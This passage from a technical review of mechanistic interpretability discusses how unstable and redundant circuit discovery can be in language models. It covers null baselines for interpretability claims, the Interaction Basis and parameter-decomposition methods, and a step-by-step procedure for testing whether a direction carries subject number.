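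Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models for circuits that continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, with separate searches for rarer and more common words. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by 37% on average, while circuits from two searches with words of the same frequency overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

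The circuits also functioned in largely the same way. In the four larger models, the connections that most frequency groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Connections that appeared for only one frequency group improved accuracy on the other groups 81–97% as much as on their own group. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

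Redundancy and instability can also occur together, when redundancy in the network makes the method unstable. If two connections do the same job, as in an OR gate, a search that removes connections one at a time keeps only one of them. A small change in the prompts can determine which one it keeps, so the resulting circuits differ. Makou and colleagues explain their results this way.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method instead of the words. Mahale examined whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about a model. Their reports would need to agree if a company used circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, such as the ablation, metric and circuit size. Every option came from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into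 a claim about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on (early, middle or late) and how many components it depends on.

Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, and 73.2% of pairs of these disagreed. The most common claim attributed the behaviour to early layers (41% of cases), and the next most common to late layers (28%). The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 4%. Standardising one choice at a time helped little, except for circuit size:

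| What all analysts have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The ablation method | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
| The circuit size | 27.5% |
| The circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The circuits found by the searches disagreed about which layers mattered most in 27.5% of pairs, even with circuit size held fixed and left out of the claim. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 42.3% of pairs, so the searches did find something about the model.

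Mahale also argues that these circuits, unlike those of Makou and colleagues, do not all do the same thing. Two circuits agreed hardly more often than chance on which prompts they got right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The smallest circuits do not reproduce the behaviour, so they are not competing explanations of it.

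The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time. If two such circuits made unrelated errors, they would agree on about 90% of prompts and still have a kappa of zero. A low kappa therefore shows that accurate circuits fail on different prompts, but they may still behave alike on most prompts. The study covers one model and one task. It shows that an analyst's choices can greatly change the reported explanation, but not how many mechanisms the model contains.

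### The case for accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Researchers who want to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do so. Scientists also accept several explanations of one thing in other fields. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms and predict the same motion.

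Two circuits for one behaviour are often only partly equivalent. They may predict the same answers on ordinary prompts but different results when a researcher removes a particular connection. Further interventions can then provide evidence against one of them, as removing circuit A did against the idea that circuit B could replace it. The choice between explanations matters less when they also agree on every intervention. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm does not determine where the network represents each variable.

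Explanations can also differ without conflicting if they answer different questions or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough for those who want a single explanation, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest also requiring a causal reason for leaving out the rest of the network.

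How much the ambiguity matters depends on the goal. One working circuit may be enough to predict a model's answers on familiar prompts. But stopping a behaviour requires knowing about every circuit that can produce it in the running model, because blocking one may leave another intact.

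## Designing methods that allow for unused directions and redundancy

Researchers can respond to these failures by adding controls to an existing method or by building a new method that ignores unused directions. Adding controls takes less work, but a badly chosen control can mislead researchers as much as using none.

### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any interpretability analysis that finds an explanation in a network where none exists, such as one with random weights.

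The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify the questions about the network that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The allowed explanations are subsets of components, and the error is the difference from the full network's output. Researchers would then report the remaining error, how much the explanation varies between samples and random seeds, and which other explanations fit equally well.

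They would also test the result against stated alternatives. To do this, a researcher repeats the analysis on B altered versions of the network or data that lack the claimed structure. If k of them score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

(1 + k)/(B + 1)

If none of 20 altered versions scores as high as the original, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Each repetition has to redo every choice made in the original analysis, as permutation calibration does for the choice of layers. If a researcher tests 12 unrelated layers at the 5% level and reports the best one, the chance of a false finding is 46%.

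More data does not resolve redundancy. The paper proves this for an OR gate whose two components, A and B, both copy the input x (0 or 1). The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which no impartial rule can break because A and B are interchangeable.

Restoration does rule out both {A} and {B}. If we set A to 1 while x is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. In a large network, however, researchers do not know beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

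### Choosing a null baseline

Each null baseline preserves some things and removes others. Beating it is evidence only about what it removes:

| Null baseline | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Network and activations | The link between inputs and labels |
| Random directions | Network, inputs and labels | The choice of direction |
| Random weights | Architecture, inputs and labels | Everything the network learned |
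| Values from other inputs | Network and natural activation values | Information specific to this input |

Shuffled labels are a weak null for claims about what a model has learned. In one experiment from the Dead Salmons paper, linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the average activation in BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than chance, the level shuffled labels would give. But at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. As the tests of sparse autoencoders showed, random networks preserve information about words in the text, such as "awful".

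This does not show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment. The random networks also contain information about sentiment, so they are too strong a null for testing whether BERT contains it, but suitable for testing whether training made it easier to read. Even in that test, BERT may fail to beat them only because the experiment was too small or the probe too simple. BERT's advantage over the random networks did grow in its later layers.

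A partly random network can isolate what the layers contribute. In Pythia-160m, a probe on the token vectors of place names explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. In the paper's control, which kept these vectors but randomized the layers above them, a probe on the last layer explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers explained significantly more than that. A researcher who compared the trained layers only with chance would have credited them with information that was already in the token vectors.

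Random directions are a weak null when activations vary in only a few directions. Suppose nearly all the variance lies in 50 of 768 dimensions. A direction drawn from the whole space captures 1/768 of the variance on average, but one drawn from within the 50 dimensions captures about 1/50, roughly 15 times as much. Almost any direction estimated from data would outperform one drawn from the whole space. If the researcher searched for the best direction, the null should also include a search.

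A null can also fail by changing nothing relevant. The Dead Salmons paper suggests random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. But an ordinary linear probe scores the same before and after the rotation, because its weights can be rotated to match, so even a real feature could not beat this baseline. The rotation is useful for testing whether individual neurons are meaningful, because it mixes the neurons together.

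When a researcher replaces a component's activations with values from other inputs, the result depends on which inputs they choose, because the swap preserves whatever the two inputs share. An attention head that identifies questions about capital cities would seem irrelevant if the replacement came from another question about capitals. A replacement from a question about a different subject would reveal the head's role, but it might change other properties as well.

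### The Interaction Basis

The alternative to adding controls is to describe the network without its unused freedom. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues start from the weights that can change without affecting the network's output. If a layer's activations are always zero along some direction, each neuron in the next layer can have any weight on that direction, so 3,072 neurons give 3,072 free parameters. Directions that don't affect the output similarly leave other weights free.

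Their *Interaction Basis* is a set of coordinates for a layer's activations that removes both kinds of direction. It uses two matrices:

G = average of f·fᵀ

M = average of Jᵀ·J

Here f is the activation and J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to f. An eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 0 is a direction in which the activation is always zero. An eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 0 is a direction in which small changes do not affect the output. The procedure has three steps:

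1. Rotate the activations to the eigenvectors of G, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and rescale the rest so that G becomes the identity matrix.
2. Calculate M in the new coordinates, rotate to its eigenvectors, and again drop those with eigenvalues near zero. Rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged, so this does not undo the first step.
3. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue in M, so that coordinates with more influence on the output become larger.

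If the eigenvalues of M are all different, any invertible linear change to the activations, with a matching change to the next weights, leaves the final coordinates the same except possibly for their signs. The method therefore does not depend on the arbitrary choice of axes that complicated the argument about illusory directions.

In the three-neuron network from that argument, the activations are (x, 0, x) and the output is x. These activations vary only along (1, 0, 1)/√2, so the first step leaves a single coordinate, and the third step makes it equal to x. This removes the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because the dormant second neuron never varies. But the basis also merges the first and third neurons, so we cannot tell from it which of them carried the signal. An idle backup component would disappear as well, which matters for predicting the effect of an ablation.

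*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that measures each direction's effect on the next layer instead of the final output. In small image classifiers, this method found a single direction in each layer that distinguishes animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction separated the two almost as well as the whole network did (AUROC 0.93 against 0.95). Principal component analysis, which considers only how activations vary, spread the distinction over several directions.

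The method did not help much with language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked position in the text, but a random selection of the others was not particularly interpretable. Principal components gave very similar results. One likely reason is superposition, since the basis can never have more directions than the layer has dimensions. The researchers chose this restriction to test whether a simpler account without superposition would work.

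### Decomposing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* allows for superposition by splitting each weight matrix into more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. Each piece has the form u·vᵀ, so it reads the activation along v and writes the result along u. The pieces must add up to the original matrix, and the method aims to need as few of them as possible on any one input. A piece is never needed if it reads a direction in which the activations are zero or writes only to a null space.

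These requirements still permit useless decompositions. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3, and we split this weight into 3, 3 and −3. We could say that only the first piece matters for input 1 and only the second for input 2. Each piece alone gives the right answer on its own input, but this is just a lookup table. If we remove only the third piece for input 1, the output is 6 instead of 3. To rule this out, the method requires the output to stay the same when the unneeded pieces are removed in any combination, wholly or partly.

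No method can test every combination of a model's unused pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 were needed at each position in the text. The other 9,800 or so can be on or off in about 10²⁹⁴⁰ ways, so the paper's method, VPD, tests random combinations and also searches for harmful ones. The earlier method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used only random combinations and recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models.

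Some of the pieces VPD found would be hard to find by ablating one head at a time. In one attention layer, one head mostly attended to the previous token, but other heads did so too. A single pair of pieces, spread across the heads, produced much of this behaviour. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, the heads that had attended strongly to recent tokens stopped doing so.

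The decomposition is far from complete. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. Its robustness to removals was also limited. Harmful combinations of removals found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 (0 means no change), and those found by a 160-step search changed them by 25.

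Requiring a decomposition to be robust to every ablation of unneeded pieces may be too strict. Suppose 10,000 unneeded pieces each change a logit by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Keeping a random selection changes the logit by well under 0.1, but keeping only the pieces that raise it changes it by 5. An adversary can therefore break a reasonable decomposition by combining many tiny effects. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness to require, and suggest basing it on the ablations researchers want to perform.

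Redundancy causes a different failure. In an OR gate with inputs A and B, a decomposition can mark A as needed and B as unneeded. As long as A stays on, changing B's strength doesn't affect the output, so the decomposition passes every combination test. The penalty on needed pieces then favours leaving B out, as a circuit search does.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, confirmed this in a small transformer they had trained to perform the same copying task in two attention layers. The decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. They also propose testing for such omissions by removing a piece from both the full model and a reduced model that contains only the needed pieces. If the removal does much more damage in the reduced model, something the decomposition left out was probably compensating in the full model. But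 the test is reliable only when the compensation is almost total, and self-repair in language models is usually partial.

Their own method reduces computation by decomposing only the part of the weights needed for chosen inputs and treating the rest as a single remainder. For web-page styling code, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they found pieces specific to completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the output directions of two pairs of these pieces swapped the completions, with little effect on other text. The training had not optimized for this result, so it is better evidence than reconstructing the original answers.

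Larger models may need a different training signal. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use sparse features of the activations to decide which weight pieces are active, and train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. They applied this method to models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, a judge had to pick out which of five texts did not belong with a given piece. It was right 62% of the time for pieces from their method and 20% of the time, the same as chance, for pieces from VPD.

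That comparison covers one matrix, so it does not show which method would describe a whole model better. As with sparse autoencoders, the pieces may also reflect the activations more than the computation, because a matrix's full output includes parts that later layers ignore. Cao and colleagues left out the requirement about removing pieces in any combination, after finding it had mixed or negative effects.

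In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a contributor was unsure whether the method could separate two circuits that the model uses on practically all inputs. Sparsity does not favor splitting them, because both are needed almost every time.

### Testing a claim about one direction

Until such methods mature, most researchers will rely on controls. Suppose a researcher claims that a direction carries the subject's number in a model that completes "The author near the senators" with "is" or "are". The following procedure combines the checks from the earlier cases:

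1. Write sentence pairs that differ only in the subject's number. Vary the number of the other noun independently, so that a direction for "senators" cannot pass. Include nouns like "child" and "children", so that a direction for a final "s" cannot pass either. Keep some nouns for testing.
2. Intervene in the residual stream at the subject, which is more of a bottleneck than the neurons of an MLP layer. Patch the whole activation in each layer to find where the number still matters at that position.
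3. Use the effect of the whole activation on the log-odds of "are" against "is" as the reference.
4. Take the difference between the average plural and singular activations as the direction, or train one to match the reference. Measure its effect on the test nouns as a share of the reference.
5. Repeat the same search for properties that should not affect the verb, and use the results as the null.
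6. Remove and restore the direction, alone and together with other possible sources of the number.
7. Check whether the patched activations are close to natural ones, and how much of the effect remains with attention frozen.

For the null in the fifth step, the researcher could use whether a noun refers to a living thing. The search would look for a direction that changes "is" to "are" when patched from "table" into "author", although both nouns are singular. This property extends to new nouns, so the search has a fair chance of finding such a direction. A random grouping of nouns would be too weak a null because it could not extend to new nouns. Whether a noun names a group would be too strong, since "team" sometimes takes a plural verb. With twenty suitable properties, the p-value could be as low as 0.048, but it would be only a rough guide because the researcher did not draw the properties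 at random.

The joint ablations matter most when removing the direction has little effect, since an earlier layer may have copied the number to the position of "near". Testing all combinations soon becomes impossible, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets:

| Components | Pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 4,096 |
| 30 | 435 | 1.1 billion |
| 156 (heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small) | 12,090 | 9 × 10⁴⁶ |

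Removing every pair of components in GPT-2 small would take 2.4 million runs with 200 test sentences. Removing the direction first and then each of the 156 components, as in the search for backup heads, takes about 31,000. This would still miss a case in which any one of three sources is enough, so the procedure also includes restoration. The twenty null searches add about twenty times the compute needed to find the original direction, but that is still a small amount when the direction is a difference of averages.

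Suppose the whole activation shifts the log-odds by 4.0, the direction by 3.6, and the best null search by 0.5. Removing the direction lowers the preference for the right verb by only 0.4, and removing the number information at "near" lowers it by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 1.9. The researcher could report that the direction transfers 90% of the whole activation's effect on the verb, and that the position of "near" can supply the number when the direction does not. The report should include the layers and combinations tested, and an uncertainty range from resampling the nouns, since sentences that share a noun are not independent. These results would not support the claim that the model stores the subject's number only in this direction.
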